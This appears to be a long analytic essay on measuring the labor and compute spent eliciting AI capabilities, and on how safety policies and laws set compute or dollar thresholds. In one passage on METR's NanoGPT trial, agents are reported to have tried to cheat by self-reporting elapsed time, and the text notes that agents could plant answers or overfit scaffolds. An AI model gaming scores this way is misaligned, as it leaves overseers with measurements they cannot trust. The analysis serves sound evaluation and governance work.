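A moderate imbalance between labor and compute reduces effort fairly little unless σ is close to 0. At σ = 0.7, a team with an 80 to 20 split has more than 70% of the effort of a balanced team. An extreme imbalance reduces effort greatly unless the inputs are good substitutes. When σ is below 1, adding more of only one input can raise effort only up to a limit. At σ = 0.7, a team that starts from an even split and adds only labor can raise its effort at most about fivefold, because compute becomes the bottleneck.

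Dollars can also measure effort when the inputs are poor substitutes. In this formula, doubling both inputs doubles effort, so the cheapest mix costs the same per unit of effort at any scale. If two teams face the same prices and each uses that mix, their spending is proportional to their effort whatever σ is. The same is true if both teams use some other identical mix, even a bad one. Dollars are a poor measure of effort when the mixes differ and at least one is far from the cheapest.

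Team A and Team B from the earlier comparison illustrate this. Each spent $130,000, but Team A put $120,000 into labor and Team B put $100,000 into tokens. Under the square-root rule, Team A's effort is 35 and Team B's is 55. If labor has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the values are 73 and 38. The order flips when labor's weight passes about 0.62, so even someone who knew σ exactly couldn't rank the teams without also knowing γ.

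### Estimates from AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, for research at leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress explosively with a fixed supply of compute, which is much less plausible if labor and compute are complements.

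If a lab minimizes its costs, the logarithm of its compute per employee should rise by σ for each unit rise in the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They fitted this line to 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

A second version counts the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest models instead of FLOP, because as those models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of fixed proportions.

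| Data or method | Compute in FLOP | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The versions give different results because they price compute in different units. Relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive, because the models grew faster than FLOP prices fell. Labs shifted their spending toward compute, which fits the inputs being substitutes if compute is priced per FLOP, and complements if it is priced per experiment.

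Both estimates are uncertain. With standard errors that allow for errors in the data (0.66 and 0.42), the 95% ranges are about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and about −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the date ranges they give for the four companies add up to 25. They also describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, although the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which indicates complements.

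The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute. They set it to a third of each lab's training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every lab in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that version accounts for 98% of the variation. They argue against the first version by saying that, if it were correct, adding training compute to it should leave the estimate unchanged. But when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, adding training compute would tend to pull the estimate toward zero even if the first version were correct.

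Other work mostly borrows or assumes a value for σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to 0.7, a figure for labor and capital in US manufacturing. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use a σ of 1 as a baseline. They estimate the weight of compute from labs' budgets, since in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its weight. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending and use 67%. With that weight, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 59%, and doubling labor alone raises it by 26%. By the same formula, Team B's effort would be almost three times Team A's. Estimating the weight from budgets assumes that labs already split their money well, which is part of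 what an outsider would like to check.

### Experiments in elicitation

All of these figures describe the search for better algorithms, not elicitation. The two versions of the estimate differ in whether they assume researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the answer may depend on the kind of work. According to Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure to what extent many small experiments could replace large ones, since some algorithms work only at large scale.

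Testers work with a finished model, so they can try a new prompt without a training run. That makes the first version, in which labor and compute substitute easily for each other, more plausible for elicitation than for pretraining research. But elicitation experiments can also be large. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, so one pass over 100 tasks costs about $1,000, the price of nearly seven hours of engineering at $150 an hour. An engineer can save money by testing a new scaffold on short tasks, but a scaffold that works for 2 million tokens may fail over 50 million. As token budgets grow, each engineering idea takes more compute to check, and labor and compute start to behave more like complements.

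Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they achieve. An institute could study elicitation this way at modest cost. If twelve engineers each spent a week on the same model, half of them with ten times the token budget of the others, labor would cost $72,000. Also varying their hours would show how well extra tokens make up for less engineer time, though only for that model and set of tasks.

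### Labor that a compute account omits

Counting only compute leaves out labor, which can badly understate the cost of a technique. The clearest case in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues is process supervision, which trains a math verifier on human ratings of each reasoning step. Its compute-equivalent gain of about 8 came from an 8-point improvement over an ordinary verifier. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, among the lowest shares in the survey, but that figure excludes the raters' work.

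*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the paper behind that result, used human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. At five seconds a label, that is about 1,100 hours of work. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues give "thousands of hours" at that speed, but that total would require closer to ten seconds per label. Even ten seconds seems fast for checking a step in a competition problem.

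Davidson and colleagues put the model's pretraining compute at about 2e25 FLOP, so 0.001% is 2e20 FLOP. On an H100 at 4e14 FLOP per second, that takes about 140 hours and costs $350 at $2.50 an hour. If labelers earn $30 an hour, 1,100 hours of labeling cost $33,000, almost a hundred times as much. The $350 leaves out the tokens for writing the solutions and the repeated retraining of the verifier as labels came in, but these are unlikely to make up the difference. Labels were so expensive that the researchers did not run full-scale tests of their choices about how to collect them.

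Other entries in the survey also leave out the cost of human labor. WebGPT, which learned to browse the web, needed 6,209 demonstrations from people and 21,548 comparisons between answers. Each of its two training stages used about 0.01% of the pretraining compute, but nobody priced the demonstrations.

Researchers have since found ways to replace this labor with inference. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of math problems with images, describes having a model continue a solution several times from a given step. If many of the continuations reach the right answer, the step counts as sound. With eight continuations of 500 tokens for each of 800,000 steps, the method would take 3.2 billion tokens. At $5 per million, that costs $16,000, about half the price of the human labels, and a small model or lower token prices would reduce the cost further. Measured in compute, elicitation effort would increase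 greatly, although the labels serve the same purpose and cost less.

Machine labels may also be worse. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for information, a language model labeled the steps. The researchers checked 50 of its records by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. When they used a leading model as a second checker, agreement beyond chance was high for final answers (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to zero for steps of pure reasoning (0.12). Reasoning steps were only about a tenth of that sample, but they are most of the work in mathematics, so low agreement on them would matter much more there.

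### What a human dollar buys in NanoGPT

Nobody has published the experiments needed to measure σ for elicitation, but one can compare what a dollar of labor and a dollar of tokens achieve on the same task. METR made this comparison in July 2026 in its NanoGPT trial, which used a contest with a fixed accuracy target and fixed hardware, eight H100s. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

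To estimate engineer time, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six improvements that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model that estimated the effort behind each accepted change gave about 10 hours per 1%. It had underestimated the hours for the six improvements by a factor of 1.58, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The correction factor is based on six cases and has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, so the figure could be anywhere from 11 to 26 hours per 1%.

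METR ran six models as agents for up to $10,000 each over five days, with 32 GPUs for experiments. An agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that look faster by chance, so whenever an agent reported progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. After this check, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Its final speedup was about 1.5%. At the estimated rate for people, the same $10,000 would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

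These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost shifts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and changes which model is ahead. The largest figure is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it seems to rest on the assumption that the agent would have gained little more by continuing.

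METR counted the cost of the agents' experiments but left compute out of the human cost. The bias is small, because each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, or roughly $280 per improvement, compared with about $3,600 of labor. The human cost also omits some labor, which may matter more. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours during the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The two contributors reported working directly on an improvement for an average of 24 hours, so including this time could double the human cost and make the agents look considerably better.

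The two sides also divided their spending very differently. Compute was less than a tenth of what the contributors spent per improvement, while experiments were 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents ran many experiments, partly because they had constant access to the GPUs, and the newest models achieved 1% to 1.5% of real improvement this way. Compute could replace labor for these easy improvements, but after that, a dollar spent on more experiments produced less improvement than a dollar spent on a person.

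The figure of 16 hours per 1% speedup can't be used to estimate an elicitation team's costs, partly because test scores have a ceiling, while training times can keep falling. NanoGPT had also already gone through 77 records, whereas a new model often has bugs and refusals that are easy to fix. METR estimates that until about the nineteenth record, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200, a twelfth of the later price. An elicitation campaign that adapts last year's scaffold to a new model is probably closer to that early stage.

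The method carries over better to elicitation, which METR expects to be one of the areas of AI research where progress is easy to verify. A tester could therefore compare how much an engineer and an agent each raise a score per dollar. The final score would again have to come from a separate test set, because a prompt can be fitted too closely to a practice set. In the contest, the maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. Some of the other changes were tuned so closely to the exact target that they would be useless elsewhere.

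### Wages and scarce skills

All of these totals depend on the hourly rate for engineers, and $150 covers only a junior researcher's $300,000 salary. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is only 40% of total compensation at AI companies, with the rest presumably in shares and bonuses. On that assumption, the same researcher costs $750,000 a year, or $375 an hour for 2,000 hours. The 400 engineer hours in the hypothetical campaign would then cost $150,000 instead of $60,000, raising the campaign's total from $122,500 to $212,500. Team A, which relied on labor, would have spent $310,000 and Team B $175,000, although their totals were equal at $150 an hour.

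The right wage depends on the question. A developer choosing between an engineer and more tokens should use the engineer's full cost, including equity. A reader comparing two organizations' efforts should probably apply one wage to both, or a lab that pays twice as much will seem to have made twice the effort for the same hours. An evaluator estimating the cost of an attack needs the attacker's wages, which may be far lower and are usually unknown. Readers can apply their own wage only if the record lists engineers' time separately from that of labelers and outside experts.

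A single wage also values every hour equally, although some hours produce much more than others. Ten of the 38 people who contributed to the NanoGPT contest produced 90% of the speedup. One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how the contest worked, and about 10 minutes on his last. He called the last one unrepresentative, but it shows that hours alone can be a poor measure of what someone put in. Elicitation depends on similar experience. An engineer who has read hundreds of transcripts of failed attempts can immediately recognize a cut-off prompt that a newcomer at the same wage may spend days looking for.

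Money can't buy this experience quickly. Suppose an institute has three weeks with a model, $50,000 worth of staff time, and $50,000 for compute. A funder then raises the total budget to $400,000, but the institute can't hire and train anyone in time, so all the extra money goes to compute. Spending grows fourfold, but effort grows only 2.6-fold under the square-root rule, or 2.2-fold with σ at 0.7. A year later, after hiring, the same $400,000 could support four times the original effort. The elasticity during a short testing window is therefore probably lower than one estimated from years of company budgets, and dollar totals are more misleading for a rushed evaluation than for a planned one.

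### Agents that do the engineering

Agents now write much of the code that elicitation engineers used to write by hand, so tokens replace some of the labor. Whitfill and Wu model this by counting researchers as the humans plus the AI copies that the available inference compute can run. If the copies were perfect replacements for engineers, an hour of engineering could be converted into tokens, and testers could add labor and inference without having to agree on σ. They would still have to add experiments to the total, as the cost of the NanoGPT runs shows.

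Current agents replace engineers only partly. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimates that models cost about 3% as much as human labor at their 50% reliability horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. For a ten-hour task at that horizon, an engineer paid $150 an hour would cost $1,500 and each agent attempt would cost $45. If attempts are independent, the agent needs two on average, for $90. If an engineer also spends an hour checking each attempt, that adds $300 and brings the total to $390, or 26% of the human price. More than three-quarters of the $390 is still labor.

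The saving is smaller if the agent keeps failing the same jobs. Suppose it always completes half of the jobs and never completes the others, and the engineer checks one attempt at each job and then does the failed ones by hand. The average cost per job is $45 for tokens, $150 for checking and $750 for the manual work, or $945 in total. That is 63% of the human price, compared with 3% for the tokens alone.

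If agents took over 300 of the 400 engineer hours in the hypothetical campaign, its total cost would fall from $122,500 to between about $89,000 and $106,000. Its recorded engineer time would fall to between 160 and 280 hours, even though the campaign achieved the same thing. A reader comparing hours would conclude that the team had tried less hard, as would a reader comparing dollars after token prices fell.

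AI tools can also change how much an engineer gets done in an hour, even when no agent works alone. METR cites two self-reported estimates of how much these tools raise researchers' productivity, about 4 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview and about 2 times in METR's own survey. Both reports urge great caution, and METR also cites evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it. If the lower figure is right, engineers with good tools do in 200 hours what would take 400 without them. A record of hours would then need to include which tools the engineers used, much as a record of GPU-hours has to include the type of chip.

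Whether cheap agents make elicitation much more productive depends on what they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, without estimating it, that research tasks are complements, so the tasks only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that the marginal value of inference in research falls when inference grows much faster than human labor. In elicitation, the remaining human work might be deciding whether a failure is a bug or a real limitation, or noticing that a test measures the wrong thing. A team that spent ten times as much on agents and kept one person for those judgments could easily end up with a worse evaluation.

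Supervision is part of that human work. In early versions of the NanoGPT task, agents tried to cheat, for example by reporting elapsed time themselves, so METR had to lock the timer and the scoring code. An agent told to raise a test score could put answers into the prompt or tune the scaffold to the practice tasks, and the result would no longer be a lower bound on the model's ability. The elicitation record should include the hours people spend preventing this and the tokens the engineering agent used. It should list those tokens separately from the ones the tested model used on the tasks, because 5 billion tokens used to build a scaffold and 5 billion used for longer attempts can improve a score by very different amounts.

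## Policies and laws that set limits in dollars or compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a set of voluntary safety commitments, specified how often and how hard the company would test its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It would treat a model as dangerous if techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost could bring out a dangerous ability. Before releasing such a model, it expected leading experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to extract harmful information. The current version contains none of these four rules.

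### Effective compute and the calendar

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is closer to a compute-equivalent gain. An increase of K means that a pretrained model improved on the relevant tasks as much as if the baseline model had been trained with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

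The weights matter because a model can improve unevenly. If it improved ninefold on science and not at all on coding, the equally weighted geometric mean would be 3, below a fourfold trigger that its science ability had already passed.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran comprehensive tests when effective compute rose fourfold or more on automated tests in risky areas, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It measured this accumulation in calendar time because it had no better way to tell how much these methods added.

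Effective compute alone would not have reflected these improvements. A model that finished pretraining in January has the same effective compute in June, even if engineers have built a much better scaffold for it. Converting elicitation gains into compute equivalents would have put both kinds of progress on one scale, but the gains vary so much between tasks that Anthropic would have struggled to pick a number.

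A footnote in the same policy allows a rough comparison of the two triggers. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, training compute for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and post-training enhancements another 3-fold, though it called the last figure informal. At the first two rates, effective compute in pretraining quadruples in a little under seven months, so a developer moving at the average pace would have reached both triggers at about the same time. Six months of post-training progress at 3-fold a year is only a 1.7-fold gain, so the six-month trigger was stricter for elicitation, if the informal estimate is about right. The weakness of the six-month trigger is that it ignores how much work the developer did in that time.

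Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, explaining that the shorter one forced teams to test often instead of testing well. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post, called the new schedule weaker than the original. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to stay low.

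The missing techniques may have mattered more than the longer interval. At 3-fold a year, three extra months amount to a factor of about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting alone gave a gain of more than 9 times on many tests, but at most 2 times on a less mathematical set.

OpenAI's first policy of this kind, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a tighter trigger. It committed the company to evaluate its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Testers would first fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. On test A, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, a score can rise 6 points between evaluations with a twofold interval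 and 12 with a fourfold interval. The hypothetical elicitation campaign added 14 points after the model's pretraining had finished.

### What replaced the triggers

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes the 2025 revision of its policy, emphasizes Capabilities Reports and evaluations designed to run at scale rather than dollar or compute limits. Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds.

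Anthropic dropped both of its triggers in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate discussion when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. The policy does not define that phrase with a numerical multiple.

| Policy | When to test or report again | How hard to try |
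|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Techniques under 1% of training cost |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every twofold rise in effective compute | Fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, or a "significantly more capable" model | "Significant effort", with no figure |

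A judgment can account for evidence that a formula misses, such as a new scaffold. But outsiders can't check it, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company grading itself. The paper also describes one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. Under the old version, crossing a capability threshold could force expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The same incentive could apply to declaring a model significantly more capable, although that only requires the company to publish an analysis.

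In version 2.2, the highest threshold for automated AI research was two average years of progress in one year. Anthropic multiplied its three growth rates to get about 35-fold growth in effective compute per year, so two years of growth was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 dropped the 1,000-fold figure but kept the idea of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

The threshold would have been unreliable anyway, because its calculation squares the informal estimate of a 3-fold annual gain from post-training enhancements. Without that factor, annual growth is about 12-fold and the threshold is about 140-fold, one-ninth of the original figure.

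The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, again uses both dollars and compute. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses if progress in overall capabilities doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain, and doubling that pace gives 81-fold a year. The example leaves out post-training enhancements. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

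### FLOP and dollars in law

A developer has to be able to calculate a legal threshold before anyone has measured the model's abilities. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, the laws count FLOP, sometimes together with dollars, instead of effective compute.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set thresholds in both compute and dollars. It would have covered a model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP if that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3e25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

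Rental prices determine whether the FLOP test or the dollar test is binding. At 4e14 FLOP per second, 1e26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. That cost nearly $140 million at January 2026 rents and about $200 million at August's, so the FLOP test would have been binding in both months. The dollar test would become binding only if rents fell below about $1.44 an hour, or about $0.48 an hour for fine-tuning.

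The dollar test would therefore have gradually exempted runs just above 1e26 FLOP as chips became cheaper, along with the smaller companies that could by then afford such runs. This is reasonable if the purpose is to spare companies with modest budgets, but the test is harder to defend as a measure of danger, because better algorithms make a 1e26 FLOP model more capable each year. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous.

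New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with similar thresholds, 1e26 FLOP and $100 million of compute. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53, the law California adopted after the veto. It keeps the 1e26 FLOP threshold for models but replaces the compute-cost threshold with a revenue threshold, reserving the heaviest duties for developers that take in more than $500 million a year. Revenue is easier to audit than training costs and doesn't change with the price of renting chips, but it doesn't measure how much work went into any one model.

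SB 53 counts the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original training run's total. The hypothetical model is exactly at the 1e26 FLOP threshold, so its first hour of fine-tuning would put it over. An elicitation campaign on a model at 5e25 FLOP could raise scores just as much and leave the model well below the threshold.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 1e25 FLOP for models presumed to pose systemic risk.

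| Rule applied to the hypothetical model | Fine-tuning needed | Multiple of the campaign's 7e21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3e25 FLOP and more than $10 million | about 4,300 |
| EU, original compute known | more than 3.3e25 FLOP | about 4,800 |
| EU, original compute unknown | more than 3.3e24 FLOP | about 480 |

Under this rule, someone who knows the model's training compute may do ten times as much fine-tuning as someone who doesn't. The dollar cost of a fixed share also depends on how much compute the model was trained with. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a third of the training compute costs about $58,000 for a model trained with 1e23 FLOP and about $58 million for the hypothetical model.

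The campaign would not have triggered any of these rules, although it improved the score on test A as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining would have. The same gap exists for the real techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey. None used more than 10% of the original compute for fine-tuning, so none would have reached a third. The thresholds also leave out engineer hours and the tokens a model uses on a task. Regulators can use a law of this kind to identify who has trained or substantially retrained a model, but not who has made one much more capable.

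### Safety buffers

Davidson and colleagues conclude that because many people can afford to improve a finished model, its developer may need to act before the model reaches a level of capability known to be dangerous. They call the gap between that level and the point at which the developer acts a safety buffer.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a safety margin in effective compute. The company aimed to design tests that would trigger when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern. Because it tested after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a model that narrowly missed the trigger could be almost fourfold past it by the next test. That would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the level of concern, so training could continue while the evaluations ran.

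Elicitation progress uses up some of that remainder. At Anthropic's informal rate of 3-fold a year, three months of progress multiplies the fourfold rise by 1.3, for a total of 5.3, which is within the sixfold buffer. With a six-month interval, the total is 6.9, which exceeds it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision that lengthened the interval, but gave a different reason. It said evaluation science was not mature enough to predict the right buffer, and acknowledged that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish one. Version 2.2 required informal forecasts of how much training and elicitation would improve results before the next round of testing.

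A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into a margin in points. If D is the score considered dangerous, b the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and M the buffer, testers should act at a score of

D − b × log₁₀(M).

Suppose 70% is the dangerous score on test A. With b at 20 and a sixfold buffer, the trigger is about 54%. The hypothetical model reached that score after its campaign, but its earlier score of 40% would have looked comfortably safe.

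The buffer is most likely to be too small where the baseline curve is flat. On test B, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, so the same sixfold buffer is worth 4 points and the trigger is 66%. The campaign added 14 points on this test too. A developer who relied on the buffer would have had the least protection on the test where elicitation helped most relative to pretraining.

Choosing M is just as hard. Some of the survey's gains were above 20, and a buffer of that size would lower the trigger on test A to 44%. But the buffer should cover only enhancements the testers haven't already applied, or it counts the same gain twice. Multiplying the gains from separate techniques would probably make the buffer too large, since techniques overlap. Davidson and colleagues also observe that many enhancements work only on sufficiently large models, so a buffer measured on this year's model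 may be too small for the next one.

The buffer also has to last until someone can act again. A developer that controls its model can retest in six months, but nobody can recall weights that have leaked or been released. SaferAI's exploratory forecast was meant for that case, but it couldn't supply a dependable rate of improvement because it rested on guessed parameters and on an "average task" that its authors considered ill-defined. If enhancements improved a released model 2-fold a year, a two-year buffer would have to be 4-fold, or 12 points on test A. At 3-fold a year it would be 9-fold (19 points), and at 5-fold a year it would be 25-fold (28 points).

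Even a correct multiple fails if the test measures the wrong thing. Effective compute based on prediction error, or on a mix of coding and science questions, may rise smoothly while a dangerous skill appears suddenly. Direct measurements on dangerous tasks, which the SaferAI forecasters also wanted, seem a better basis for any buffer used in real decisions.

### Attacker budgets

Anthropic's 1% rule was an attempt to state how much effort an attacker might put into a stolen model, but it was ambiguous about the unit. The 2023 policy refers to 1% of the "total training cost", while the later summary of changes describes the rule as using 1% of compute for elicitation. The hypothetical campaign used about 0.007% of the pretraining compute for fine-tuning and at most another 0.01% for inference. In dollars, the whole campaign cost 0.07% of a pretraining bill of about $174 million. Nearly half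 of the campaign's cost was engineers' wages, which a share of compute doesn't include. Under either reading, the campaign was far smaller than the allowance, which would be worth about $1.7 million.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this standard with one of matching the expected efforts of adversaries. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to give its researchers enough resources, including scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The policy defined a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. One weapons threshold covered people who had funding and up to a year to work, but no specialized expertise at the start. For a higher threshold, version 3.4 describes a stronger group that has millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates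 of top programs.

These are budgets for an attacker's whole project, so only part of the money would go to eliciting the model. They are also too vague to set a single test budget. "Millions" could mean $2 million or $9 million, and a year of patient work has no obvious equivalent for an institute with three weeks of access. They are still more useful than a share of training cost, since an attacker's funds don't grow just because the developer trained a larger model.

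A dollar budget and a compute multiple inform different parts of a safety decision, and an evaluator can use them in sequence. Suppose the attacker can spend $2 million on elicitation, about 16 times the cost of the hypothetical campaign, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points on test A. The estimated score this attacker could get out of the present model would then rise from 54% to about 66%.

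This attacker's score is 4 points below the dangerous score of 70%. If nothing else changed, scaling up pretraining compute by a factor of 10^(4/20), or about 1.6, would close that gap. A rule that requires the next test only after a fourfold rise would schedule it too late. However, Version 2.2 let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit smaller than fourfold when a model was just below a threshold.

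Both steps depend on slopes that testers would have to measure, and extending the spending curve 16-fold is risky because many such curves flatten. The dollar figure also becomes outdated as token prices fall. If most of the attacker's money went on tokens and their price fell tenfold before the next test, the same $2 million could buy about 10 more points, taking the score past 70% without any further training.
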